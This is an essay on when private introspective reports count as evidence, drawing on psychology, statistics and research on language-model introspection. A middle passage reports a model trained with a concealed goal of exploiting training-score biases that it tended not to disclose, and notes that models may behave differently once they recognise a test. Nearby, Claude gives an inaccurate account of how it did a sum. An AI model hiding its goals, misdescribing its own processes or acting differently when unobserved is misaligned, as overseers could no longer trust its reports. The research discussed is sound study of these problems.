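# The One-Reporter Problem: When Private Introspective Reports Count as Evidence, and How They Are Checked

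## What is the one-reporter problem?

The one-reporter problem is the problem of deciding when someone's report of their own mental process counts as evidence about that process, and how anyone could check it. For example, a woman who has just rented a flat says that she chose it for the light in the kitchen. Her friends can visit the flat, compare its rent with the others on her list and ask the agent how long she stood at the window, but they can't observe her making the choice. She is the only possible witness to it, so nobody can repeat her observation in the way that a second laboratory repeats a measurement.

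The name is a label for an old difficulty, familiar in the science of consciousness, and not an established term. In the abstract of a seminar at Stockholm University, Maja Spener writes that researchers cannot observe consciousness from the third person, so they have to trust what the subject tells them. Andy McKilliam reports in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* that some authors want to stop using introspection as evidence altogether. Spener answers the pessimists that the charge of unreliability breaks down into several independent problems, and that experiments can address each one separately.

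The difficulty now arises with AI systems too. A chatbot will readily explain why it gave an answer or how sure it is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2026) points out that these systems learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so they can sound introspective whether or not they are introspecting. In both settings, the reporter is the person or AI system that describes its own states or processes, and the observers have to judge those states from outside evidence.

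### Sincerity, accuracy and access

The woman may not be sincere. She may have taken the flat because a former partner lives across the road, and prefer not to say so. We can check her sincerity with everyday evidence, such as whether she has a motive to mislead and whether she told her sister the same story. But her sincerity would only establish what she believes her reason was.

Whether the report is accurate is a separate question, and answering it requires a standard other than the report itself. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, built one for decisions very similar to hers. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of hypothetical homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then stated how much each attribute had counted. The researchers fitted mathematical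 models of decision-making to the choices to estimate the weight each attribute had carried, and compared these estimates with the weights participants reported. This method requires many choices. The woman with the flat has made only one, and many different sets of weights could have led to it.

Even if her report is accurate and the light did decide the matter, we don't know how she came to say so. She may have noticed the light influencing her. Or she may have reasoned afterwards that people like bright kitchens, and that this flat had one and the others did not. A stranger with the floor plans could have reasoned the same way. Morris and colleagues compare this to the difference between hearing a song in your head and concluding that one must be playing there because you have been humming it. To test which was happening, they showed each person's choices to a paid observer, who estimated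 how much weight the person had given each feature. If observers do as well as the people who chose, inference from the choices is enough to explain the accuracy, without assuming a private view of the process.

Confabulation is a sincere but false account of one's own reasons, built from plausible guesses that a stranger could also make. It differs from lying because the speaker does not intend to deceive. It is harder to catch than a random mistake because the speaker gives the reason a listener would have guessed anyway. The same guesswork sometimes produces a correct report, but that report still contains no information from introspection. A liar, by contrast, may know her own reasons very well. So an answer to one of the questions does not settle the others, and evidence that a person is honest does very little to show that she knows why she acted.

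### Reports of states, reasons and dispositions

"My head hurts" and "I am picturing the kitchen" report current states. "I chose it for the light" gives a reason or cause. "I would refuse a basement flat, however cheap" states a disposition, meaning what the speaker would do in a situation that has not come up. An outsider has different ways of checking each kind of report.

Reports of current states have the strongest traditional claim to authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) distinguishes several versions of that claim, including infallibility and incorrigibility, which people often confuse. A judgment about one's own mind is infallible if it cannot be false. It is incorrigible if nobody else could show it to be false, even if it is. Richard Rorty defended incorrigibility in 1970 as the mark of the mental. On this kind of view, if a person considers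 carefully whether she is in severe pain and concludes that she is, nobody is entitled to overrule her because her face is calm or a brain scan lacks the usual signs of pain. The main objection is that if introspection is a causal process leading from a state to a separate judgment about it, a stroke or surgery could break the link, and the judgment would be wrong. The objection seems correct, but it gives an observer no way to find out when the link has broken, and behaviour and injuries are only weak evidence either way.

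Even Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, the psychologists best known for doubting people's accounts of their reasons, accepted that people can be nearly certain of their current sensations. Reports of reasons are weaker evidence because they include a causal claim. If someone says she chose a flat for its light, she implies that without the light she would have chosen differently or been less inclined to choose it. Feeling drawn to the light doesn't establish this, because something she never noticed may have influenced her more. But the causal claim also makes her report easier to test, since an observer can show comparable people the same flat with the blinds down and see whether they still want it.

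Reporters have even less of an advantage when they report dispositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody can know by introspection alone that she will feel depressed if her candidate loses in November. She can perhaps know her present attitude to the election. Similarly, "I would refuse" partly expresses a present intention, which the speaker may be well placed to report, and partly predicts how she would act under pressures she isn't currently feeling. A friend who has watched her give in to similar pressures for ten years might predict this better. But such predictions are easy to check if someone can arrange the situation and watch what happens.

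People mix these kinds freely in ordinary speech. "I love bright rooms, so I took this one, and I'd take it again" contains all of them, and confirming the first clause should not make anyone much more confident in the last.

### Peculiar and privileged access

In *Introspection and Evidence*, the philosopher Alex Byrne distinguishes two kinds of advantage the reporter might have, which people usually conflate when they talk about "privileged access."

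Peculiar access is a way of learning about one's own mind that cannot be used to learn about anyone else's. In Byrne's example, whatever method a person uses to discover her own itch, she cannot use it to discover someone else's. She needs to see the other person's behaviour or a recent insect bite, or be told about the itch. Similarly, she can know that she sees the moon without checking which way her eyes point or whether they are open.

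A person has privileged access to her own mind when the beliefs she forms about it by introspection are more likely to amount to knowledge than the beliefs she forms about other minds by the usual routes. This comparison sets no minimum standard of accuracy. Byrne imagines a novice astronomer who mistakes the pole star for Venus, and so is rather bad at knowing whether he sees a planet. He is probably even worse at knowing whether his colleague sees one, since her eyes may be closed or her telescope may be pointing somewhere unexpected. He therefore has privileged access to what he sees, even though his reports about it are poor.

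Peculiar access may often explain privileged access, but it does not guarantee it. Donald Davidson argued that because sincere statements about one's present thoughts do not rest on evidence, they escape the failings of conclusions that do, and so have an authority that no one else's statements can have. Byrne replies with the example of a clairvoyant who predicts horse races. The winners pop into her head without evidence, and she sometimes knows the result this way, yet she may be wrong most of the time. Similarly, the woman in the flat has a way of telling that her friends lack, but this alone is no reason to think it is a good one.

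A person can also have an advantage without any peculiar method. On one reading of Gilbert Ryle, which Byrne mentions but does not endorse, people learn about themselves the same way they learn about others, by observation. The woman might still know herself better than her friends do, because she has been present at all of her own decisions and they have seen only a few. She would then have more ordinary evidence, which a friend could in principle also gather. Testing whether she has any further advantage requires holding the outside evidence equal. *Privileged access*, in the strict sense that matters for testing, is a reporter's ability to know its own states better than an observer who has the same outside evidence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies this standard to AI systems. A system with privileged access to its own state should judge that state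 more accurately than a different system that has read the same text.

### Language models as reporters

The AI systems in question are language models, programs that predict the next word or part of a word in a text. A language model writes whole paragraphs by adding each prediction to the text and predicting again. It contains a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of simple connected units that pass numbers forward, each layer turning them into something more abstract than the last. The strengths of the connections are the model's weights. An algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights during training, adjusting them over a vast number of examples whenever the model's predictions are wrong.

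The first and longest round of training, pre-training, gives the model its broad knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, or on feedback about which answers are better, and it changes the weights again to change the model's behavior. A developer can fine-tune a model to describe itself in a certain way, and the description may then be correct for reasons unrelated to self-inspection. Lindsey's example is a model that correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard design) because it was trained to write that.

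A model's hidden state is the set of numbers, also called activations, that the network computes in its layers while it processes a particular text. "Hidden" means only that these numbers lie between the input and the output. The hidden state changes with every word, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that many current models write before they give a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that didn't write a chain of thought answered that it was a sugar cube. A model that did listed candidates, including a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, checked them against the clues and chose the coffee bean. A model continues from the text it has already written, so these steps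 can help it reach a better answer. But they are not a direct record of the model's hidden state.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case much like that of the woman and her kitchen. Researchers traced what happened inside the company's model, Claude, when it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit, which combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the standard method taught in school, carrying the 1. This explanation was inaccurate, and anybody could have given it without seeing the model. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them without such guidance.

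It is harder to say whether that answer was sincere, because it is unclear what a language model would have to believe in order to be sincere. A separate Anthropic experiment produced something closer to insincerity. Researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a concealed goal of exploiting biases in the automatic scoring used in training. The model tended not to disclose the goal when asked directly, but the researchers could find traces of it in the hidden state. A tester can check a model's report about its own dispositions by making the same request a thousand times and counting the refusals, which no one can do with a person. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so a model that writes "I would refuse", and does refuse throughout the test, may behave differently outside it.

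Researchers also disagree about what a model's report must do to count as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires only that the report describe an internal state accurately and that a causal process link that state to the report. Lindsey adds that the causal path must stay inside the model and not pass through text it has already written, which anyone could read, and that the model must register the state in some form before putting it into words. He reports some success by these criteria but calls it highly unreliable. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) require privileged access and also evidence that the model represents its own states as such. They argue that everything a model writes depends on its hidden state, including a verdict on whether a review is favourable, and nobody calls that verdict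 introspection. They judge the evidence so far insufficient. The first paper's two requirements are mostly enough for someone who only wants to know whether to believe a given report, since an accurate report that depends on the state it describes is useful whatever it is called.

A language model's internal states are less private than a person's. Whoever runs the model can record every number in its hidden state, and can repeat the recording later with the same input. But the numbers are hard to interpret. Anthropic acknowledged in March 2025 that its tracing method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of tens of words.

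## Why can a single reporter not prove its own reliability?

A reporter's record of answers can't show whether it is reliable, though observers may be tempted to judge by it while brains and hidden states remain so hard to read. Suppose a man's phone asks him at random moments whether he is anxious, and over a year he answers yes 38% of the time. Even fifty years of these sensible-looking answers couldn't show whether he is a good judge of his own anxiety.

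### What one report is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after a yes = odds before it × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the man says yes when he is anxious, and the false-alarm rate is how often he says yes when he is not. Suppose he is anxious 30% of the times the phone asks, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Before he answers, the odds that he is anxious are 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. A yes multiplies those odds by 4, to about 1.71, a probability of about 63%. A no divides them by 4, lowering the probability to about 10%.

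A report is evidence exactly when the hit rate and the false-alarm rate differ. If they are equal, a yes leaves the odds unchanged. A high hit rate is not enough by itself, since someone who always says yes has a hit rate of 100%.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), use the same two rates to describe partly reliable witnesses. A witness whose rates are equal is a "randomizer" who might as well flip a coin. A consistent liar, with a hit rate of 0 and a false-alarm rate of 100%, is an excellent source, but only if the listener knows he is a liar and so can reverse what he says. Bovens and Hartmann assume that the listener knows both rates, as a doctor might for an established medical test, but nobody has measured them for the man and his anxiety.

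### Three explanations of the same record

The man's overall rate of yes answers combines his hits and his false alarms. He is anxious 30% of the time and says yes on 80% of those occasions, which gives 24% hits. He is calm 70% of the time and says yes on 20% of those occasions, which gives 14% false alarms. His overall rate is therefore 38%.

If a man says yes 38% of the time when asked whether he is anxious, that figure alone can't show whether his answers are reliable. A perfect reporter who is anxious 38% of the time would produce it, and so would a consistent liar who is anxious 62% of the time. A worthless reporter who says yes 38% of the time whether he is anxious or not would produce it too, although a yes from him gives no evidence of anxiety and a yes from the perfect reporter makes it certain.

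More answers would only make the 38% figure more precise. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) explain in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that you test for identifiability by assuming you know everything observable exactly, then checking whether you could work out the hidden quantities. Here you could not, because one observed frequency cannot determine three unknowns: how often the man is anxious, his hit rate and his false-alarm rate.

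Asking the reporter how reliable he is doesn't help either. His answer is another report, with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate, and the worthless reporter may be just as confident. An observer could judge him by whether his answers seem plausible, but then the observer's judgment depends on what they already believed. For example, someone who expects people to be anxious 38% of the time will find no fault with his record.

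Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, review the same difficulty in medicine, where a doctor often has a fallible test and no way of establishing who is really ill. With one test and one group of patients, there are three unknowns (the test's two error rates and how common the disease is), and the analyst has to get two of them from elsewhere. If we knew that the man reports anxiety 80% of the time when he is anxious and 20% of the time when he is not, we could use his overall reporting rate of 38% to work out how often he is anxious: (0.38 − 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3. Knowing those rates would require calibration, which means measuring his accuracy on cases whose answer is already known, and philosophers dispute how far anyone can do this for introspection.

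### How many reporters are enough?

Additional reporters can make up for missing facts if their errors are independent given the truth. That is, once we know whether the man is anxious, learning that one reporter was wrong doesn't change how likely another is to be wrong. A "reporter" here can be anything that gives a yes-or-no answer about the state, including a spouse, a blood test or a computer program.

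With k such reporters, there are 2^k possible patterns of answers. The frequencies of these patterns must add up to 100%, so an observer learns 2^k − 1 separate numbers. The unknowns are two error rates for each reporter and the frequency of the state itself, or 2k + 1. Walter and Irwig give the count for up to five reporters:

| Reporters | Observed frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
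| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |

A second reporter rules out many explanations, but not all of them. If two people judge the man's anxiety independently, each with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, they will both say yes 22% of the time. Two perfect reporters would both say yes 38% of the time, and two worthless ones about 14%. But the man could instead be anxious half the time, and both reporters could have a hit rate of about 65% and a false-alarm rate of about 11%. Each would still say yes 38% of the time, and both together 22%. A third reporter of the same quality could separate these two cases, but only over a long record, because all three would say yes 15.9% of the time in the original case and 14.1% in the alternative.

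The general solution relies on how often reporters agree beyond what chance would produce. Let π be how often the state is present and d be a reporter's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. If their errors are independent, the rate at which reporters 1 and 2 both say yes exceeds chance by π(1 − π)d₁d₂. In the example, this excess is 0.22 − 0.38 × 0.38 = 0.0756, which equals 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6. With three reporters, an observer can measure the excess for every pair. Multiplying the excess for reporters 1 and 2 by the excess for 1 and 3, then dividing by the excess for 2 and 3, cancels d₂ and d₃ and leaves π(1 − π)d₁². The observer can then find π from how often all three say yes.

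This calculation always has two solutions. Reporters who are right 80% of the time about a state that is present 30% of the time produce the same patterns as reporters who are wrong 80% of the time about a state that is present 70% of the time. An observer has to assume that the reporters do better than chance to rule out the second possibility. The calculation also fails if one reporter's answers are unrelated to the state, because that reporter's excess agreement with the others is zero and the calculation would have to divide by it.

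In more complicated cases, even having as many observed frequencies as unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. Allman and colleagues cite Goodman's example of four yes-or-no measurements of a state with three possible values. There are 15 observed frequencies and only 14 unknowns, but infinitely many solutions fit.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a practical method for estimating each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. The method starts with a guess about each case, uses the guesses to estimate how often each observer errs, uses those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats until the estimates stabilize. The paper's data included five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery.

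Walter and Irwig apply this kind of model to three radiologists who had read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. The model estimated that about 5% of the men had it and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of the cases. Treating the majority opinion as correct would have lowered the estimated miss rates to 15%, 25% and 16%, because a case that two radiologists overlook then counts as healthy. The model's estimates are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points on the miss rates. Walter and Irwig warn that one radiologist may appear weaker either because that radiologist is less accurate or because the other two make the same mistakes. Three reporters provide just enough data to estimate the error rates, so the data cannot also be used to test whether the errors are independent.

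### Two measurements in two settings

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found a way to estimate error rates with only two tests by giving both to two groups of people with different disease frequencies. Each group supplies three frequencies, making six. If the tests' error rates are the same in both groups, there are also six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the frequency of the disease in each group.

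They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. They estimated that about 3% of the school group and 72% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that the first test missed 3.4% of cases and the second 3.1%. Unusually, the estimated miss rates could be checked, because the sanatorium study had also given both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture. The first test had missed 3.0% of these patients and the second 3.3%.

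The agreement is impressive, though it covers only the missed cases, not the false alarms. It is also a little surprising, because Hui and Walter say independent errors are a reasonable assumption when tests have "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their own example used two skin tests.

For the anxious man, the two tests could be his own answers and a wristband that measures his heart rate, and the two settings could be working days and holidays. The method would then require him to judge his anxiety equally well in both settings. This may be false if he expects to be anxious at work and says yes more readily there. The method would also require the wristband, because adding settings isn't enough when he is the only reporter. Each new setting adds one known frequency, how often he says yes, and one unknown, how often he is anxious, so the observer still has two more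 unknowns than frequencies.

### Asking the same reporter again

One reporter who gives the same answer three times does not count as three reporters. If a yes is 80% likely when the man is anxious and 20% likely when he is not, three independent yes answers would raise the probability that he is anxious from 30% to about 96%. But if his second and third answers merely repeat his first, the probability stays at 63%, its level after the first answer, because we would then expect the same repetitions whether he was anxious or not.

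Repeating a question measures consistency, which is how often a reporter gives the same answer. Inconsistency limits how accurate the reporter can be. If two answers about the same state disagree in 20% of cases, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 10% of all the answers are wrong. But consistent answers can also be wrong. A man who thinks he is anxious whenever he has drunk coffee may give the same wrong answer every time he is asked. A person's anxiety may also pass before the question is repeated. A tester can avoid this problem with a language model by giving it exactly the same input again, but any systematic error will remain.

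In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared consistency with accuracy on questions from a graduate-level multiple-choice science test and a mathematics competition, all with known answers. Participants in a graduate computer science course had collected 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, asking each question 50 times. Greater agreement was only weakly associated with greater accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match.

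On the science questions, the full GPT-4.1 model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller version of the model was less consistent and slightly more accurate. Shuffling the answer options showed that some of the agreement came from a preference for particular positions in the list. These models date from 2025, so the 48% is not a current figure, but Ding found the same overconfidence in a smaller check on newer Claude models. These questions had an answer key, but there usually isn't one when a model reports on its own hidden state, so observers can check only whether its reports agree with each other.

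### Reporters who share mistakes

Agreement between different people can be equally weak evidence. Bovens and Hartmann imagine a murder inquiry in which one witness says the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and another that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. Although these reports fit together well, they support each other very little if the witnesses have conferred, or if they all saw only the jacket and inferred the rest. To be independent, each witness must have observed the fact they report.

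Introspective reports can easily fail this condition. The man may say he is anxious because he knows he has a deadline and assumes that deadlines make him anxious. If his wife says the same for the same reason, they agree because of the deadline, whether or not he is anxious. This is particularly likely when people confabulate, because observers tend to make the same guesses they do.

Copying matters even when it is only partial. Suppose a second reporter, with the usual rates of 80% and 20%, copies the first half the time and judges independently otherwise. Two yes answers then raise the probability from 30% to 72%, whereas two independent ones would have raised it to 87%. In the extreme case, three copies of the worthless reporter always agree, and the three-reporter calculation gives the result that all of them are perfect and the state is present 38% of the time. A fourth copy would fit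 that result just as well. Walter and Irwig warn that shared errors generally make observers agree more than independent ones would, which leads the model to overestimate their accuracy.

Copies of a language model are obviously not independent reporters, because they have the same weights. Different models are more independent, but not by as much as their number suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

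*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) later reported similar results. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

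When two reporters both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they necessarily give the same answer, so we need to measure how often they fail on the same cases. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable measure: among pairings in which at least one model is wrong, the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Calculating it still requires knowing the right answers.

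Shared errors also affect an observer who uses one model to check another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the rest. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct, and it underrated more accurate ones. A model that checks another model's self-description could approve a false explanation because it would have given the same one.

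### A different kind of measurement

The most useful second reporter is therefore one whose mistakes have different causes. An instrument is a natural candidate, but its mistakes can still share a cause with the man's. If coffee makes his heart race and also makes him think he is anxious, he and his wristband will both wrongly report anxiety. A detector trained to reproduce his answers would be even worse, because it would learn his mistakes too.

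Several more copies of Claude might well have repeated its schoolbook explanation of how it added 36 and 59. Anthropic's tracing method could also go wrong, but for different reasons. A measurement like this can serve as the second reporter if observers also know its error rates or can compare it with the model's reports in settings where the state occurs at different rates. They shouldn't treat the measurement as error-free, because, as Walter and Irwig note of medical tests, doing so makes the test under examination look worse than it is.

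## Why are some cues available only to the one who acts?

The anxious man has information about his morning that his wife lacks and his wristband did not record. For example, he nearly cancelled a meeting but changed his mind, and he told no one. A private cue is information that a reporter has and a given observer lacks. Without private cues, a reporter could do no better than an observer who reasons equally well.

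### Where private cues come from

Some private cues come from the way the brain controls movement. When the woman with the flat reaches for a pen to sign the lease, her brain sends a command to her arm muscles. On the standard account, it also sends a copy of the command, called an efference copy, to regions that process sensation, which use it to predict what the movement will look and feel like. When you glance from left to right, for example, the image of the room sweeps across your retina, but the room seems to stay still because your brain has predicted the sweep. If you shut one eye and gently press the side of the other through the lid, the room seems to jump because your brain had no command from which to predict the motion.

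The copy of the motor command exists before the arm moves, so a person can know about her own movement a fraction of a second before anyone sees it. But she learns very little from it about her reasons. If she is signing a lease, the command that moves the pen is the same whether she wants the flat for its light or because a former partner lives across the road.

Memory provides a more useful private cue. In 1997 the psychologist Asher Koriat proposed a "cue-utilization" account of how people judge whether they have learned something. Suppose a student is memorizing pairs of words and has to say how likely she is to remember each pair tomorrow. Koriat argued that she infers this from cues rather than by inspecting the strength of each memory. Someone watching her could make the same kind of inference from the public cues, such as how closely the two words are related and how many times she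 has studied them. But she also notices how easily the second word comes to mind when she sees the first, and the observer cannot feel that ease.

Options that someone considers and drops without mentioning them are also private. The woman might have thought about a cheaper flat near her mother's house and rejected it because the kitchen was dark. Her friends know only about the flats she visited, all of them expensive, and might conclude that she cares about the neighbourhood. When she reports a reason, she makes a claim about what would have changed her decision, and her memory of the cheaper flat is evidence about that. The evidence isn't conclusive, because she could also be wrong about why she rejected that flat.

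Finally, a reporter has a personal history, which is the easiest kind of cue to share. The woman may dislike dark kitchens because of a miserable winter in a basement ten years ago. Her sister may remember that winter better than she does, and a stranger could read about it in a diary.

### How private cues leak

People can often work out a private state from its effects on behaviour. Patel, Fleming and Kilner (2012), in *Inferring subjective states through the observation of actions*, tested whether observers could judge how confident someone was in a decision by watching only that person's hand.

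In each round, a participant saw two images in quick succession, each with six striped patches. In one image, one patch had a stronger contrast than the others. The participant chose an image by moving a marble into the left or right hole of a board, then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The researchers kept adjusting the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. They filmed two people doing 200 rounds each and discarded ten clips that ran longer than six seconds, leaving 390. Every clip began 0.3 seconds before the hand moved, so viewers couldn't tell how long the person had hesitated. The 13 observers in the analysis had done the task themselves before they watched the clips and guessed the confidence ratings.

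People moved the marble faster when they were more confident, and the observers used this speed to guess how confident they were. For 12 of the 13 observers, faster movements went with significantly higher guesses, and the guesses rose and fell with the ratings the filmed people had given. The guesses also distinguished right decisions from wrong ones better than chance, although the observers never saw the images. When the researchers corrected for each observer's tendency to guess high or low and averaged the guesses, the average distinguished right from wrong decisions better than any single observer did.

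The observers seemed to judge confidence by comparing the movements they saw with their own. Those who moved more slowly than the people in the clips mostly rated those people as more confident than themselves, and those who moved faster mostly rated them as less confident. Patel and colleagues suggest that observers simulate the action with their own motor system, but accept that people may instead have learned what confident movements look like. The link between speed and perceived confidence seems robust. *Linking differences in action perception with differences in action execution* describes a later experiment with 69 people, including patients with movement disorders, all of whom adjusted their guesses to the speed of the hand.

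The two filmed people still judged their own decisions better than the observers did, but they also had more outside evidence. They had seen the images and knew how long they had taken to decide, so their advantage does not establish privileged access in the strict sense. *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication* notes that people use the difficulty of a task and their own response time to judge their confidence. An observer who had both cues might close some of the gap.

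### When private cues mislead

A private cue helps only if the reporter interprets it correctly. As Singh and colleagues note, people can seem to be consulting their memory when they are only responding to familiarity. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter showed how this happens in a 1992 study. They gave people difficult arithmetic problems, some of them many times, and asked them to decide in a split second whether they could retrieve each answer from memory or would have to calculate it. Later, the researchers kept some of the familiar pairs of numbers but changed the operation, so the answer was new. People still tended to think they could retrieve it. An outsider with a list of the earlier problems would have known that they couldn't.

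Outsiders can also know a person's character better than she does. In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire had 165 people rate their own personalities and had each of them rated by four friends and up to four strangers. She then checked all the ratings against the participants' results on a series of behavioural tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits, while their friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, such as intelligence and creativity. Participants, friends and strangers judged traits related to extraversion, such as talkativeness, about equally well.

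Vazire explained the pattern by two features of a trait: how easily others can observe it, and how much people want to have it. Anxiety is often invisible to others, and she thought people had relatively little motive to misjudge their own, so their private cues give them an advantage in judging it. They lack this advantage with talkativeness, which is obvious to everyone. Most people want to be intelligent, which biases how they interpret what they know about themselves. Their friends have less evidence but also less reason to judge them favorably.

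Language models show a similar bias. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports that models predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general. It also reports that a separate model that had read the same record of past behaviour predicted the models' behaviour better than they did.

### Private from whom?

A language model's hidden state contains much more information than the text it writes. At each step, the network calculates a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next, but only one appears in the text. The others are a little like the flat the woman rejected on the bus, except that whoever runs the model can print the whole list. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with enough computing power can do this.

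In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared what a model reported about its hidden state with what an outsider could read from it. They gave OLMo 3, a model with published weights, nine short numbered sentences such as "The dog barks loudly." While the model processed one of the sentences, they added a vector to its hidden state without changing the words, then asked the model which sentence they had altered. They also trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to answer the same question from the hidden state.

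Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing among nine options. By the end of basic training, the probe had reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The gap depended heavily on where the researchers altered the state. When they did so at a later layer, the finished model was right only 37.7% of the time. These results show that a hidden state can contain information that an outsider can easily extract but the model fails to report. They don't show how well the model could report on its ordinary processing, because the disturbances were large and artificial.

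Whether the altered sentence is a private cue depends on the observer. Someone who sees only the prompt can identify it with at most 11.1% accuracy, because the words are the same whichever sentence the researchers altered. The finished model has much more information about the alteration than that person, but less than someone who has the probe. The same is true of people, to a smaller extent. For example, electrodes on the woman's arm would detect muscle activity slightly before the arm moved.

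A claim of privileged access needs to specify what the observer is allowed to see. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) say a model has "strict privileged access" to a quantity if the model can access it through its internal states but an observer who knows only the text going in and out cannot reliably recover it. Singh and colleagues point out that even "text" is ambiguous here. An observer who reads one conversation may be unable to tell how much weight a model gives to price when it chooses between flats, but an observer who can ask it to make thousands of choices can estimate the weight.

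Aoki and colleagues also built a task that hides the relevant quantity from readers of the text. They told a model to write the same sentence on every turn and to maximize a score, but didn't tell it how they calculated the score. They used a probe that read the model's hidden state for a property such as positive sentiment. A reader would see only the repeated sentence and a series of numbers. The task tests whether a model can control its internal state, which is harder than reporting it. Across four models, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a significant effect in the expected direction, but the effects were small and inconsistent.

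### Comparing reporter and outsider at equal cost

An observer who has a language model's weights and input can recompute its whole hidden state, so the model has no cues that are private from that observer. But interpreting the hidden state might take a great deal of computation, which the observer could avoid if the model could report the answer.

Song and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, define introspection as a process that gives an AI system information about its internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. The clause about special knowledge presumably excludes people such as an experimenter who knows a setting because she chose it. The definition compares the amount of computation, not the time taken, so an outsider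 doesn't fail the comparison merely by having a slower computer.

They motivate the definition with a thermometer example. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, wakes him and shows him the reading, and he says he has a fever. His report is accurate, and his body temperature caused it by way of the thermometer, so it meets the two requirements that Comșa and Shanahan set in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* The report may be useful, but nobody needed it to learn that he had a fever, because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer just as easily.

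The definition is stricter than it may look, because some outsiders need very little computation. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own hidden states. Simple classifiers did as well as the models or better, even though they saw only the initial numerical codes for the input words, before the network had processed them. Success at this task therefore does not by itself show self-knowledge.

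It can also be unclear how to count the computation an observer uses. The probe that Rubin and colleagues used reads the hidden state after 25 of the network's 64 layers, while the model has to run all 64 to answer. The probe therefore needs less computation for each question, and it is also more accurate than the finished model, which suggests that the model has no privileged access here. But the researchers first had to train the probe on 288 examples with known answers. The definition doesn't settle whether to include this training in the probe's computation, or whether the known answers count as special knowledge. The training adds a lot of computation if an observer plans to ask only one question, but a negligible amount per question if she plans to ask a million.

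### Can a model tell its own temperature?

Song and colleagues tested their definition on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its next word. The network gives each candidate word a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A word that scores 1 point higher than another is e^(1/T) times as likely to be picked, where T is the temperature. That is about 7.4 times as likely at a temperature of 0.5 but only about 1.9 times at 1.5, so a higher temperature makes unlikely words more common.

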